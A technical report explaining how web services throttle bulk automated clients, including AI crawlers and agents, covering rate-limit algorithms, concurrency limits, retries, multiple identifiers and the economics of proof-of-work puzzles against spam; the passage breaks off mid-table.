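# Rate limits, quotas, pricing and proof-of-work as throttles on automated action

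## What a throttle limits, and against whom it is counted

A throttle is any mechanism that limits how fast or how much a client can use a service without banning it. The client is the program that connects to the service, such as a web browser, a phone app or a script. Websites, software services and AI companies all throttle their clients because a program can send requests far faster than a person can, and often faster than the service can answer them.

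MusicBrainz, a free encyclopedia of recorded music run by MetaBrainz, lets anyone download its whole dataset at once. In 2025, AI companies gathering training data ignored the download and had their programs load the site one page at a time, according to MetaBrainz's *MusicBrainz Server update, 2025-12-16* (2025). At that pace the job would take hundreds of years, and the traffic overloaded the servers and shut out legitimate users. When the programs moved on to ListenBrainz, a sister service, MetaBrainz removed some functions without notice and required callers to identify themselves to use others.

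A few dozen machines can take down a large site. In May 2023, somebody rented 64 machines from Amazon and used them to send the Internet Archive, a large digital library, tens of thousands of requests a second, causing an outage of about an hour (The Desk, *Scrapers briefly cause outage at Internet Archive*, 2023). Small sites also get heavy bot traffic. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a database of charitable donors reports 3.6 million bot requests in a single day, an average of about 42 a second.

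Programs of this kind are crawlers, which fetch web pages in bulk, usually by following links from one page to the next. Search engines and much scientific research depend on them, as EFF, a digital-rights group, points out. Careless crawlers, though, raise a site's hosting costs and can take it offline. An agent is a newer kind of program, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, such as comparing flights and then booking one. Both crawlers and agents can read the pages that a site makes for people or use an API, an interface made for programs. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that the web's rules of access assumed a single visitor who moved at human speed and answered for their own conduct. It proposes that sites slow agents down rather than block them all.

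### Five throttles, and a limit nobody set

A **rate limit** caps actions per unit of time. MusicBrainz allows each application one call per second to its API and may block the IP address of anyone who goes faster.

A **quota** caps total use over a longer period. Under Music Story's *Rate Limiting*, a trial account at the music-data company gets 200 requests a day, and once those are used it gets no more until the next day. A quota differs from a rate limit only in the length of the period, and engineers use the words loosely. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, applies "quota" to any allowance within a time window. It also describes services that combine several limits, such as 10 requests a second, 60 a minute and 1,000 an hour. A client sending requests as fast as those limits allow would use up its minute's allowance in six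 seconds and, if it continued at 60 a minute, its hourly allowance in just under 17 minutes.

A **concurrency limit** caps how many requests may be in progress at once. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, uses one alongside a rate limit. Under Crossref's *Updates to REST API rate limits*, an anonymous client may make 5 requests a second but have only 1 in progress at a time, while a client that supplies a valid email address may make 10 a second and have 5 in progress. The server's response time determines which limit the client reaches first. If each response takes a full second, the anonymous client can complete only one request a second, well below its rate limit of five. It reaches the rate limit first only when responses take less than a fifth of a second. A concurrency limit therefore restricts slow requests most, and these often use the most server resources, but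 the operator doesn't have to work out how much each request uses.

Under a **money price**, the client pays per action or batch of actions. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries over 16% of global internet traffic according to Bandara and colleagues, introduced a scheme under which crawlers pay for the pages they fetch.

**Proof-of-work** requires a client to solve a computational puzzle before the server will serve it. The puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) traces the idea to defences against spam and floods of connections. In a typical puzzle, the client must find a number that, when combined with text from the server and put through a standard scrambling function, gives an output starting with a set number of zero bits. No shortcut is known, so the client has to guess. Twenty zero bits take about a million guesses on average, and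 the server checks the winning guess with one calculation. Economic models are needed to judge whether this is enough work to burden bulk senders.

The cost of running a trained model also limits agents. This inference cost recurs each time an agent reads a page or decides what to do next, and AI companies usually meter it in tokens, the units of text that language models read and produce. Xu and Li base their argument on the contrast with a plain script, which can repeat the same request for almost nothing. Inference cost has weaknesses as a throttle. The website neither sets nor collects it, and it falls whenever models get cheaper to run. An agent that can write a script can also pay for the inference needed to write it once, then use the script to repeat the requests.

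### What a refused client gets back

Web servers answer every request with a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The code for a client over its limit is 429, "Too Many Requests", which Nottingham and Fielding (2012) added to the web's standards in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*. The server may attach a Retry-After header, a machine-readable line that tells the client how long to wait. In Nottingham and Fielding's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour and tells a client over that limit to wait 3,600 seconds. The header can also give a date and time instead of a number of seconds (http.dev).

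Services don't all signal a refusal in the same way. MusicBrainz refuses clients over its limit with code 503, "Service Unavailable", which elsewhere usually means that the server itself has a problem. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, sends 429 to a client over its limit and 503 for an overloaded database or a similar fault. If the response has no Retry-After header, Wikimedia asks clients to wait at least five seconds or to back off exponentially, multiplying the wait by a fixed factor after each refusal.

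All of this assumes that clients slow down when told to. Polli and colleagues say that their headers do not stop anyone from sending requests, and refusing a request still takes the server a little work. Nottingham and Fielding therefore allow a server under attack to drop the connection instead of sending a 429. In 2023, a small number of organisations sent Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away copies of much of the web, more than 100 times as many requests as its storage could serve, sometimes millions a second. They did not back off properly when the requests failed, and other people then got errors even when they sent a single request. Refusing a request protects the databases behind the server that receives it, but does much less to protect that server.

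### Three questions to ask of any throttle

1. What does the service count?
2. Against which identifier does it count?
3. What does another identifier cost?

Most services count requests because requests are easy to count. This is a crude measure, since one request may fetch a small stored page and the next may start a long search. Polli and colleagues provide for two other units, bytes sent and requests in progress, and AI companies often count tokens. Services sometimes keep the crude measure because a better one is harder to build. Crossref, for example, had hoped to set different limits for different types of request but had to postpone that.

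An identifier is whatever the service keeps the count against. Nottingham and Fielding deliberately left the choice of identifier open, and services choose very differently. An IP address is the numerical address from which a connection arrives. A whole office may share one, and one company may hold thousands. An API key is a string of characters that a service issues to a customer, whose program sends it with each request. An account is a registration with the service and may have several keys. A person or company is presumably behind the account, but Xu and Li note that logging in proves only control of the account, and a program can log in too.

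MusicBrainz's rules, dated 2012, apply three checks in order: whether the application is sending too many requests, whether the IP address is sending more than one a second, and whether the servers as a whole are receiving more than 300 a second. Three hundred addresses can reach the overall limit while each stays within its own. Once that limit is reached, the third check refuses requests regardless of who sent them, so a request from someone looking up one album is as likely to be refused as one from a crawler.

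In 2026, Wikimedia introduced rate limits that rise with how much a client discloses about itself. A client known only by its IP address gets 500 API requests an hour, an ordinary browser gets 1,000, and a program that logs in gets 10,000. Programs approved by the community get more. Wikimedia did this partly to reduce the share of API requests from clients that did not identify themselves, which it put at around 33%. The higher limits give crawlers an incentive to identify themselves, since doing so raises their limit twentyfold, and Wikimedia gains someone to contact when a crawler causes problems.

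The answer to the third question usually determines whether a limit stops someone who is trying to get round it. Suppose a site of 1.5 million pages, the size of PatronView, adopted Wikimedia's lowest limit of 500 requests an hour. Copying the site would take 125 days from one address but only a day from 125 addresses, and no address would exceed the limit in either case. Security researchers call the use of many false identities by one party a Sybil attack. Residential proxies, services that relay traffic through home internet connections, sell the addresses for it.

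Honest customers run into the same question. A developer with two API keys under one username, puzzled by a run of 429 errors, asked on Wikimedia's issue tracker whether a limit of 5,000 requests an hour applied to each key or to the account. If it applies to each key, a user can double the allowance by clicking a button to create a second one. MusicAPI prevents this by counting all of a partner's keys together toward a limit of 300 requests a minute, according to its *Rate limits and errors*. A partner who wants a larger allowance could still open a second account, which might require an email address, a phone number, a payment card or a passport, and some of these are much harder to obtain than others.

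A money price and proof-of-work, by contrast, apply to each action, so a client that sends a million requests must pay or compute for a million, however many names it uses. The exception is when each new name comes with a free allowance, and then the third question applies again. Inference cost works the same way. This is much of why charging appeals to a service that has no good way to tell its visitors apart. The drawback is that a poor student and a rich AI company face the same charge.

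### Four purposes

Services throttle for at least four reasons, and often don't say which one they have in mind.

The most common purpose of a throttle is to protect capacity, so that the servers stay up and everyone gets a share of them. A delay is enough for that. Crossref says users can still get the data they want, though it may take a little longer. Deterring abuse requires more, because the operator wants the spammer or copyist to give up, and a patient one may not mind a delay. A rate limit can keep a publisher's site running smoothly and still let a crawler take every article by the end of the month.

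Raising revenue is a different goal from reducing load. Wikimedia directs high-volume commercial users to Wikimedia Enterprise, a separate service for them, and a tight free limit gives them a reason to switch. If a price is so high that every crawler leaves, it frees up the servers but earns nothing, and if it is so low that they all pay without noticing, it earns money but doesn't slow them down.

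The remaining purpose is to give people time to notice harm. MicroWiki's *Rate limits*, the policy of a small online encyclopedia, explains that a wiki relies on contributors to undo each other's bad edits, which works only as long as they can keep up. Most Wikimedia projects allow logged-out users eight edits a minute. A server can easily handle that rate, but it lets one vandal make 480 edits an hour, which contributors might struggle to review. The important measure of such a limit is its headroom, the ratio between the activity it still allows an abuser and what an ordinary user needs. If an operator raises the limit to suit a few busy volunteers, vandals can make more edits too.

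Throttles also affect people they were not meant to limit. In January 2026 the Wiki Education Dashboard, a tool for classes that edit Wikipedia, began to get 429 errors when its users tried to log in, although its traffic had not changed much. The reply in Wikimedia's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* attributed the errors to how the tool identified itself in its requests, which violated a policy that Wikimedia had recently begun to enforce with stricter limits. The fix was presumably easy, but a service that monitors only its server load would not detect that legitimate users were unable to log in.

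### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence on how well throttles work are useful for different questions. Researchers can calculate exactly how many requests a given limiter will allow for one identifier, but not how many identifiers a client will use. Economic models estimate how high a charge would have to be to make bulk sending unprofitable, but they are only as accurate as the guesses they use about what senders earn. In controlled tests, researchers run known programs against a challenge to see which ones pass. The results are clear but apply only to those programs, and better ones come out every few months.

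Server logs and surveys come from real sites under real load, but the operator has to guess which visitors were programs and will miss the best-disguised ones. Measurements of proxy networks bear directly on the third question because they show how many addresses a buyer can get. Before-and-after cases, such as the charges and reading limits that Reddit and Twitter introduced in 2023, show how people responded to a real change, though other things usually changed at the same time. A reported incident proves that a throttle can fail but is little evidence of how often, because people rarely report failed attacks. Price series show whether the cost of one more action is rising or falling, but not whether that cost deterred anyone.

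## What each limiting algorithm guarantees, and the bursts it lets through

A limiter keeps a small record for each identifier. When a request arrives, it checks the record, admits or refuses the request, and updates the record. It guarantees that it will admit no more than a certain number of requests in any period of a given length, whatever the client does.

*A Calculus for Network Delay* (Cruz, 1987) built a theory of delays in data networks on guarantees of this kind. Cruz assumed only that the data a user sends in any interval stays below a value that depends on the interval's length, and called this a burstiness constraint. Traditional theories treated traffic as random, but this constraint involves no probabilities, so it also holds for a client that knows the algorithm and times its requests to get as many through as possible.

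If each identifier is limited to 100 requests a minute, a client that times its requests well can get 100 to 200 through in 60 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

### Windows

The fixed window needs only a counter. The limiter adds one for each request it admits, refuses requests once the counter reaches 100, and resets it to zero at the start of each minute. It never admits more than 100 requests in any minute on its own clock. But a client can send 100 in the last tenth of a second of one minute and 100 in the first tenth of a second of the next, and all 200 pass within a fifth of a second. If it sends another 100 at the following reset, 300 pass in a little over 60 seconds.

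Longer windows allow bigger bursts. A limit of 6,000 requests an hour allows the same average rate as 100 a minute, but a fixed one-hour window can let 12,000 requests through around the boundary between two windows.

A sliding log closes this gap by storing the time of every request it admits. When a new request arrives, the limiter deletes the times that are more than 60 seconds old and admits the request if fewer than 100 remain. No 60-second period, wherever it starts, can then contain more than 100 admitted requests. Jiang (2026), in *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking*, proves that this guarantee holds exactly when each request comes more than 60 seconds after the one 100 places before it. The limiter can therefore decide with one comparison, but it must still store the times of the last 100 admitted requests.

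*How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* (Desgats, 2017) explains that Cloudflare's limiter doesn't keep a log because of the memory it would need, and gives the example of a limit of 5,000 requests an hour. At eight bytes for each stored time, such a limit could take 40 kilobytes per client, or 40 gigabytes for a million clients.

A log can also lock out honest clients for a long time. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for encrypted web connections, used to apply most of its limits over a sliding one-week window. Subscribers could use up their whole allowance in a few moments by repeating one request, and then couldn't get a certificate for days (Frank, 2025, *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*).

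Cloudflare chose a compromise, the sliding-window counter. It stores two numbers, the count for the previous window and the count for the current one, and estimates how many requests arrived in the last 60 seconds:

estimate = (previous count × share of the old window still in view) + current count

In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. The last 60 seconds include three-quarters of the previous minute, so the estimated count is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, and one more request would take the client over the limit.

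With a limit of 100, the limiter refuses any request that would take the estimate above 100. If a client sends 100 requests at the very end of a minute, the estimate is still almost 100 a moment later, so the limiter refuses the second burst that a fixed window would have admitted. But the formula treats those 100 requests as evenly spaced over the minute, so the estimate falls steadily through the next minute, even though they are all less than 60 seconds old. Halfway through that minute, the limiter has room for 50 more. If the client keeps sending, the limiter has admitted 99 more after 59.4 seconds, which makes 199 requests in just under 60 seconds.

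The estimate can also be too strict. If the client had sent its 100 requests at the start of the old minute, then 15 seconds into the new one it would have sent nothing for 75 seconds. The estimate would still be 75 requests, so the limiter would admit only 25 more.

Desgats compared the counter's decisions with the true rates for 400 million requests from 270,000 sources. The counter wrongly admitted or refused 0.003% of the requests, about 12,000, and its estimate differed from the true rate by 6% on average. Three sources got through despite exceeding the limit, each by less than 15%, and the limiter didn't penalise any source that was under it. This is good evidence about ordinary traffic, but the sources presumably weren't timing their bursts to exploit the counter, so the measurement doesn't rule out a client that gets nearly double the limit.

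The formula also leaves out a delay in Cloudflare's design. The servers update their counts in the background to avoid slowing requests down, so a client over the limit keeps getting through until a flag reaches every server in the data centre. Each data centre keeps its own counts, which works for limits on IP addresses because traffic from one address normally goes to the same data centre. A limit on API keys would let more requests through, because a customer with machines on three continents could get a separate allowance at each data centre those machines reached.

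### Buckets

A token bucket holds up to b permits and gains r permits per unit of time until it is full. (Engineers call the permits tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens of language models.) Each request takes one permit, and the limiter refuses requests when the bucket is empty. Turner's *A Proposed Bandwidth Management and Congestion Control Scheme for Multicast ATM Networks* describes a version for data networks in which the user states an average rate and a maximum burst. The network refills the user's pool of tokens at the average rate and caps it at the maximum burst.

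At the start of any period of length t, the bucket holds at most b permits, and it gains at most rt more during the period. Every request that passes uses one permit, so at most rt + b requests can pass. Jiang traces this bound to Cruz, and Wroclawski (1997), in *RFC 2211 Controlled-Load Network*, wrote it into an internet standard, under which a sender's data must stay within rT + b over every period of length T.

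With a refill rate of 100 a minute and a capacity of 100, a client can get 200 requests through in its first minute, 100 at once and then one every 0.6 seconds. An operator who wants no more than 100 in any minute has to make the refill per minute and the capacity add up to 100. A refill of 90 a minute with a capacity of 10 would do this, but it would limit a steady client to 90 requests a minute instead of 100.

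Operators tolerate bursts because legitimate use is uneven. Tarjan reports in *Scaling your API with rate limiters* that the online payments company Stripe studied its traffic and then let users briefly exceed their cap for events such as flash sales.

The same tolerance helps abusers. *Performance Characterizations of Traffic Monitoring, and Associated Control, Mechanisms* (Berger, Eckberg and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a phone call split into small packets. While talking, a speaker sends a packet every 6 milliseconds, for 354 milliseconds on average, and then pauses for an average of 650. The rate during speech is therefore about 2.8 times the overall average. A limiter set to the average rate needs a deep bucket to avoid cutting speakers off mid-sentence. Setting it to the rate of speech avoids this, but lets a cheat send at 2.8 times the average all day. Berger and colleagues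 conclude that no limiter can detect excess quickly, raise few false alarms and leave little room for cheating all at once. They would rather have the network mark excess packets and drop them only if it gets congested than discard them immediately.

In a leaky bucket, each request adds a unit of water, the water leaks out at rate r, and the limiter refuses any request that would make the bucket overflow. The water level always equals the capacity minus the number of permits that a token bucket would hold, so the two algorithms make identical decisions.

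Engineers also use the name for a queue that holds requests and releases them at a fixed pace. The queue eliminates bursts by making the client wait. If 100 requests arrive together and the queue releases one every 0.6 seconds, the last one waits 59.4 seconds.

The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) makes the same decisions as a token bucket but stores only one number, the time when the next request is due at a steady pace. For a limit of 100 requests a minute, that pace is one every 0.6 seconds. The limiter admits a request that arrives no earlier than a set tolerance before the due time, then moves the due time 0.6 seconds later. If the request arrives after the due time, the limiter instead sets the next due time to 0.6 seconds after it arrives. Without that step, a client idle for an hour would have saved up 6,000 requests.

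A tolerance of 59.4 seconds allows a burst of 100 requests. The hundredth request, sent at the same moment as the first, is exactly 59.4 seconds early and passes. The 101st is 60 seconds early and must wait 0.6 seconds.

Let's Encrypt replaced its logs with GCRA. According to Frank, reads of its busiest database table fell by over 99%, and total database operations fell by 80%. The new system grew from 12.6 million stored times to over 30 million within a week without noticeably slowing down. Subscribers also benefited, because a bucket refills continuously. An earlier patch to one of the weekly limits had already cut the wait after a refusal to about 1.4 days by letting subscribers earn back requests one at a time.

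Two buckets together can limit how fast a client uses up its burst. Aboul-Magd (2007), in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives the combined bound as the smaller of the ordinary rT + b and a second bound with a higher rate and a very small capacity. If the operator adds a cap of 5 requests a second to the bucket of 100, the client can still get 200 requests through in its first minute, but it now needs about 30 seconds to use up the initial burst.

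For a limit of 100 a minute, the worst cases are:

| Algorithm | Stored for each identifier | Most in a split second | Most in any 60 seconds | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | one counter | 200 | 200 | 6,100 |
| Sliding log | up to 100 times | 100 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Sliding-window counter | two counters | 100 | 199 | under 6,100 |
| Token bucket or GCRA, capacity 100 | one or two numbers | 100 | 200 | 6,100 |
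| Leaky bucket as a queue | the waiting requests | 1 | 101 | 6,001 |

Over an hour, the algorithms differ by less than 2% in how many requests they allow, so the choice between them makes almost no difference to somebody copying a website over several weeks. It matters when 200 requests arriving at once would crash the server.

### Concurrency limits

A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress. The limiter adds one to a count when a request starts, subtracts one when it finishes, and refuses new requests while the count is at its maximum. It doesn't measure time, so a client's request rate depends on how long its requests take.

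By Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, the average number of requests in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes. With 10 slots, requests that take 0.2 seconds each can run at 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 a second. An AI agent's call to a language model might take 20 seconds, in which case the same 10 slots allow 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 calls a second, or one every two seconds.

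If the service also has a rate limit of 100 requests a minute, the limit on requests in progress becomes the stricter of the two when requests take longer than 6 seconds each. Stripe's current documentation lists defaults of 100 requests a second and 50 in progress, so its threshold is half a second.

The same reasoning also bounds bursts. Each slot can start one request immediately and another whenever the last one finishes. If no request takes less than s seconds, c slots can start at most c + ct/s requests in time t. This is the token bucket's formula, with a capacity of c and a refill rate of c/s, except that the speed of the server sets the rate. When an overloaded server takes twice as long per request, its clients get half the rate without anyone changing a setting, while a token bucket would keep admitting requests at the same rate. A concurrency limit does little against a flood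 of short requests, because 10 slots allow 10,000 requests a second if each takes a millisecond.

### When requests differ in cost

If a server takes 1 millisecond to fetch a stored page and 1 second to run a search, then 100 requests a minute can require anywhere from 0.1 to 100 seconds of work. An operator who sets the limit low enough to keep searches from overloading the server will also refuse people reading stored pages, whose requests take almost no work.

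One remedy is to set a separate limit for requests that take more work to serve, as Stripe does. Most of its individual functions allow 25 requests a second, and search allows 20. A more general remedy, from networking, is to make larger packets use more tokens. Under the rule in *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, a packet of size S passes only if the bucket holds at least S tokens, and it uses up S of them. If requests likewise use tokens in proportion to the work they take, the bound is still rt + b, but it limits their total work instead of their number. Wroclawski's standard also counts very small packets as if they had a set minimum size, so that a flood of them can't pass using almost no tokens.

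Language models have the same problem in an extreme form. One request may contain a question of 50 model tokens and the next a document of 100,000, so 100 requests could contain anywhere from 5,000 to 10 million model tokens. AI services therefore count model tokens, usually alongside requests. Model tokens are still an imperfect measure of the work, since writing one generally takes more computation than reading one.

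A service can't measure the length of an answer until the model has finished writing it. It can reserve enough tokens for the longest answer the client has asked for and return the unused ones later, but this ties up allowance that the client may never use. Or it can admit any request that finds the bucket above zero and deduct the tokens afterwards. If it then allows c requests at once, each using up to m tokens, the client can exceed the usual bound by as much as cm. For ten requests of 4,000 tokens each, that is 40,000 tokens. Without a concurrency limit the overshoot is unbounded, which is a good reason for a service that deducts afterwards to have one.

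### Retries

These guarantees cover only the requests that a limiter admits. Clients usually retry refused requests, often all at once. If 1,000 clients use up their allowance for a fixed window and are all told to wait until the next minute, they will all return at the same instant.

Exponential backoff doesn't fix this by itself. If every client waits 1 second after the first failure, 2 after the second and 4 after the third, they all retry together at 1, 3 and 7 seconds, in bursts that are further apart but just as large.

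Random delays spread out the retries. If each of the 1,000 clients picks a random moment in the next 40 seconds, an average of 25 return each second. Because they choose independently, the number rarely goes far above that, and a server with room for 50 extra requests a second would almost always cope. Ten thousand clients would need 400 seconds to return at the same rate. A client can't tell how many others are waiting, but repeated failures suggest that there are a lot of them, so it makes sense to lengthen the random delay after each refusal, as Stripe's documentation recommends.

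Retries can also make a slow service fail. Tarjan describes Stripe users who got frustrated waiting for a slow function and tried again, which added to the load and slowed the function further. Attempts multiply when several layers of software retry. If an agent, the tool it uses and the tool's connection library each make up to three attempts, one persistent failure can produce 27 requests.

A client can avoid most refusals by running its own token bucket, as Stripe also suggests in its documentation. The bucket has to cover everything that shares the identifier, because, as Stripe warns in its guide for enterprise developers, several processes that each stay within the limit can exceed it together. It should also be a little stricter than the server's bucket, since requests sent at a steady pace can bunch up on the way. Jiang gives a formula for this, again from Cruz. If delays vary by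 up to D, a stream sent at rate r with a maximum burst of b can arrive with a burst of b + rD. At 100 requests a minute, delays that vary by up to 6 seconds can add 10 requests to the burst.

A client that retries constantly instead of backing off loses none of its allowance, because a token bucket doesn't change when it refuses a request. If many clients share one bucket, as in an office behind a single IP address, the one that retries constantly will take most of the tokens as they appear, and the ones that back off will get very few.

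Some of the clients that never stop retrying are neglected. Let's Encrypt found that programs with expired domains or faulty settings made nearly half of all attempts to order certificates, and almost never succeeded. It now counts consecutive failures for each pair of account and domain, and pauses the pairs that keep failing.

### Many identifiers

A party with k identifiers has k buckets. Their bounds add up, so it can get up to k(rt + b) requests through in time t. Jiang attributes the general result to Cruz, and Wroclawski's standard likewise adds up the refill rates and capacities of streams that share a reservation. An abuser can reach this bound because the buckets fill independently and nothing prevents emptying them all at once.

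Servers that don't share their counts have a similar effect. If a site runs on 20 machines and each enforces the limit separately, a client whose requests reach all of them gets 20 buckets under one name. Desgats says this is why Cloudflare couldn't use the limiter built into its web server software.

At 100 a minute with a capacity of 100, one identifier can fetch 6,100 pages in an hour. Copying a site of 1.5 million pages in an hour would therefore take 246 identifiers, and copying it in a minute would take 7,500. The capacity b matters more when the abuser copies the site faster, because it supplies half of the pages an identifier can fetch in a minute but less than 2% of those it can fetch in an hour.

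An abuser who discards each identifier after one burst never waits for a refill. Each request then costs the price of a new identifier divided by the bucket size b. If an identifier costs one cent and comes with a full bucket of 100, each request costs a hundredth of a cent, and lowering the refill rate r doesn't change that. The operator could start every new bucket empty, but an honest newcomer's browser would then need 30 seconds to load a page of 50 files.

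A limit works better when it is counted against something that costs money. Let's Encrypt asks for no contact details, so it based its first limit on registered domains, which people have to pay for. One of Stripe's quotas allows an account an average of 500 read requests per transaction over 30 days, with a minimum allowance of 10,000 a month. An account with no sales could use that up in 100 seconds at the full rate of 100 requests a second, so a fake account isn't worth much for reading data in bulk.

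Engineers developed these algorithms for data networks, which can turn away new connections. Under Wroclawski's standard, a network accepts a new stream only if it has the capacity to carry it. The most cautious network operators refuse a stream if its bucket, added to those already promised, would exceed that capacity. Others promise more than they have, but only if they are confident that customers won't use it all. Most websites use the bucket without this check and give every new visitor a fresh allowance, so a site's operator has no control over k.

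The remaining option is to limit total requests, as MusicBrainz does with its overall cap. Stripe does this more selectively. Tarjan describes four limiters there, two of which apply to each user separately. In the month Tarjan was writing, the rate limiter had rejected millions of requests, many from runaway test scripts, and the concurrency limiter had rejected 12,000.

The other two limiters respond to the state of the whole system. One reserves a share of Stripe's servers, such as 20%, for critical requests like creating a charge, and rejects less important requests that would use that share. The other acts when the processes that answer requests start to fall behind. It drops test traffic first, then more important traffic if needed. It had rejected only 100 requests that month. Tarjan advises operators to build limiters that let everything through if they break, which keeps the service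 running but means the guarantees hold only while the limiter works.

These two sort requests by importance and ignore who sent them, so an abuser gains nothing from extra identifiers. They protect payments from a flood of requests to list past charges, but not from a flood of other payments.

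## Whether a computing charge can deter bulk senders: the economic models

A client can get around a rate limit by using more identifiers, but not a charge per action. The idea of charging in computing time began with email, when Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that anyone who emails a stranger should first have to do some computing for that message. They thought ordinary fees might deter junk mail, but they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly bother a friend but would add up to months for somebody sending a million messages.

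### How the puzzles work

Dwork and Naor called the computation a pricing function and set three requirements for it. Computing it should take a moderate amount of time, such as 10 seconds, and checking the result should take very little, such as a hundredth of a second. Computing it for many messages together should also take as much work per message as computing it for one, so that bulk senders get no advantage.

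The sender's program runs the message, the time and the recipient's address through a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length string of bits, and then solves a puzzle based on that string. The recipient's program recomputes the string, checks the answer, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. Changing the recipient's address changes the string, so the sender has to solve a new puzzle for each recipient.

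*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler scheme that Back invented independently in 1997. It uses the zero-bit puzzle described earlier, except that the sender's program hashes each guess together with the recipient's address and the date instead of text from a server. The finished result is called a stamp.

Each bit of the output is as likely to be 0 as 1, so if the stamp needs d zero bits, each try succeeds with probability (1/2)^d. The program needs 2^d tries on average, and each extra zero bit required doubles the work. The recipient only has to hash the winning number once. According to the manual page in Debian, a free operating system, this check takes the same small amount of work however difficult the stamp was to make.

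Each try at computing a stamp is independent, so a long run of failures doesn't make the next try more likely to succeed. About one stamp in seven takes more than twice the average time. An ordinary sender will occasionally notice a long wait, but for a spammer computing thousands of stamps, the long and short waits average out.

Since the stamp contains the recipient's address, nobody else will accept it. The recipient's program also keeps a list of the stamps it has received and rejects repeats. The date keeps this list short, because the program can reject any stamp more than, say, a week old and so doesn't need to keep old stamps on the list.

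Dating the stamps doesn't prevent stockpiling, because, as Back points out, an attacker could spend a year making stamps for a single day and then use them all at once. One remedy is to include something in each stamp that nobody could have known in advance, such as that week's winning lottery numbers. A website can simply send each visitor a fresh puzzle, as sites using the anti-crawler program Anubis do. It can also make the puzzles harder when its server is busy.

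### Slow machines and fast ones

A puzzle that takes a new computer a few seconds can take an old one minutes. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (2005), in *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions*, timed 20-bit hashcash on five machines bought between 2000 and 2002. Each stamp took 1.1 seconds on a server and 19 seconds on a handheld organiser.

Processors differ in speed much more than memory chips do. Burrows therefore suggested puzzles in which the computer spends most of its time waiting for memory. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) describes a version in which the sender's program walks through a table of about four million random numbers. The number at each stop helps determine the next stop, so the program can't fetch the numbers ahead of time. A walk has 2,048 stops and succeeds only if a hash of the result ends in enough zeros. At a fifth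 of a microsecond per stop, a 10-second puzzle takes the sender about 24,400 walks, of which the recipient repeats only the successful one.

Dwork and colleagues tried both kinds of puzzle on ten machines. The slowest, a television set-top box, took 43 times as long as the fastest at hashcash, but only 4.6 times as long at the memory puzzle. Abadi and colleagues, with a similar design, found ratios of 17.5 and 4.5 on their own machines.

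The table has to be too big to fit in the cache, the small, fast memory on the processor. In 2003, 16 megabytes was enough, but many processors now have larger caches, so the table would have to be bigger.

### Laurie and Clayton's calculation

Dwork and colleagues estimated that a 10-second puzzle would cut the output of a spammer's machine from hundreds of thousands of messages a day to about 8,000. Spammers would then need at least 250,000 machines to keep sending two to three billion messages a day. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and whether ordinary people could still send their email. An arithmetic error in the workshop version affected several of the results, and they issued a corrected version that September.

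One model starts with a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day. Electricity adds 25 cents and a share of an internet connection up to 25 more, for a total of about a dollar. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, so a machine had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. With 86,400 seconds in a day, a puzzle that took more than 4.3 seconds per email would make the machine lose money.

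But spammers could raise their prices, and had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. Laurie and Clayton estimated from press reports that about one spam email in 33,000 (0.003%) led to a sale. At 0.1 cents per email, each sale would cost the advertiser about $33. Some advertisers could afford that, since a mortgage lead was worth $50 and a mobile phone sale about $85.

Laurie and Clayton calculated that if a spammer earns 0.1 cents per email, the puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds per email to keep each machine below 2,000 emails a day. This assumes that the spammer has 100 machines and wants a wage of a dollar a day from each, on top of covering its cost. A spammer who only wanted to cover the cost of the machines would need 1,000 emails a day from each, so the puzzle would have to take 86 seconds.

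Laurie and Clayton then used industry figures to estimate how much email ordinary people send. They arrived at about 25 billion legitimate emails a day from 260 million machines, or roughly 100 per machine. Around 40% of these came from mailing lists, which they exempted because a list can't solve a puzzle for every subscriber, leaving about 60 per machine.

A limit of 2,000 emails a day is 33 times that average. But spammers would buy fast machines, while everyone else would use what they had. Even with a memory-bound puzzle, the fourfold difference in speed would cut the limit for slow machines to 8 times the average. With hashcash, it might not exceed the average at all. A stamp that took 43.2 seconds on the fastest machine tested by Dwork and colleagues would take 31 minutes on the set-top box, limiting its owner to 46 emails a day.

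Spammers can use hijacked computers instead of buying their own. In early 2004 a virus called MyDoom infected one in 85 customers of a large UK internet provider, which would mean about three million machines worldwide at the same rate. Hijacked machines cost the spammer almost nothing to run, so Laurie and Clayton asked how many puzzles they could solve rather than what the solving would cost. They assumed a million machines and aimed to cut spam to 250 million messages a day, or 1% of legitimate email. That target limits each machine to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. The headroom is about 4, with no adjustment for speed because hijacked machines are much like everyone else's. With three million machines the limit would be 83 messages a day, barely above the average for legitimate users.

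| Spammer | Limit per machine per day | Seconds per email | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys machines, earns 0.005 cents an email, no wage | 20,000 | 4.3 | 83 |
| Buys machines, earns 0.1 cents an email, wants a wage | 2,000 | 43.2 | 8 |
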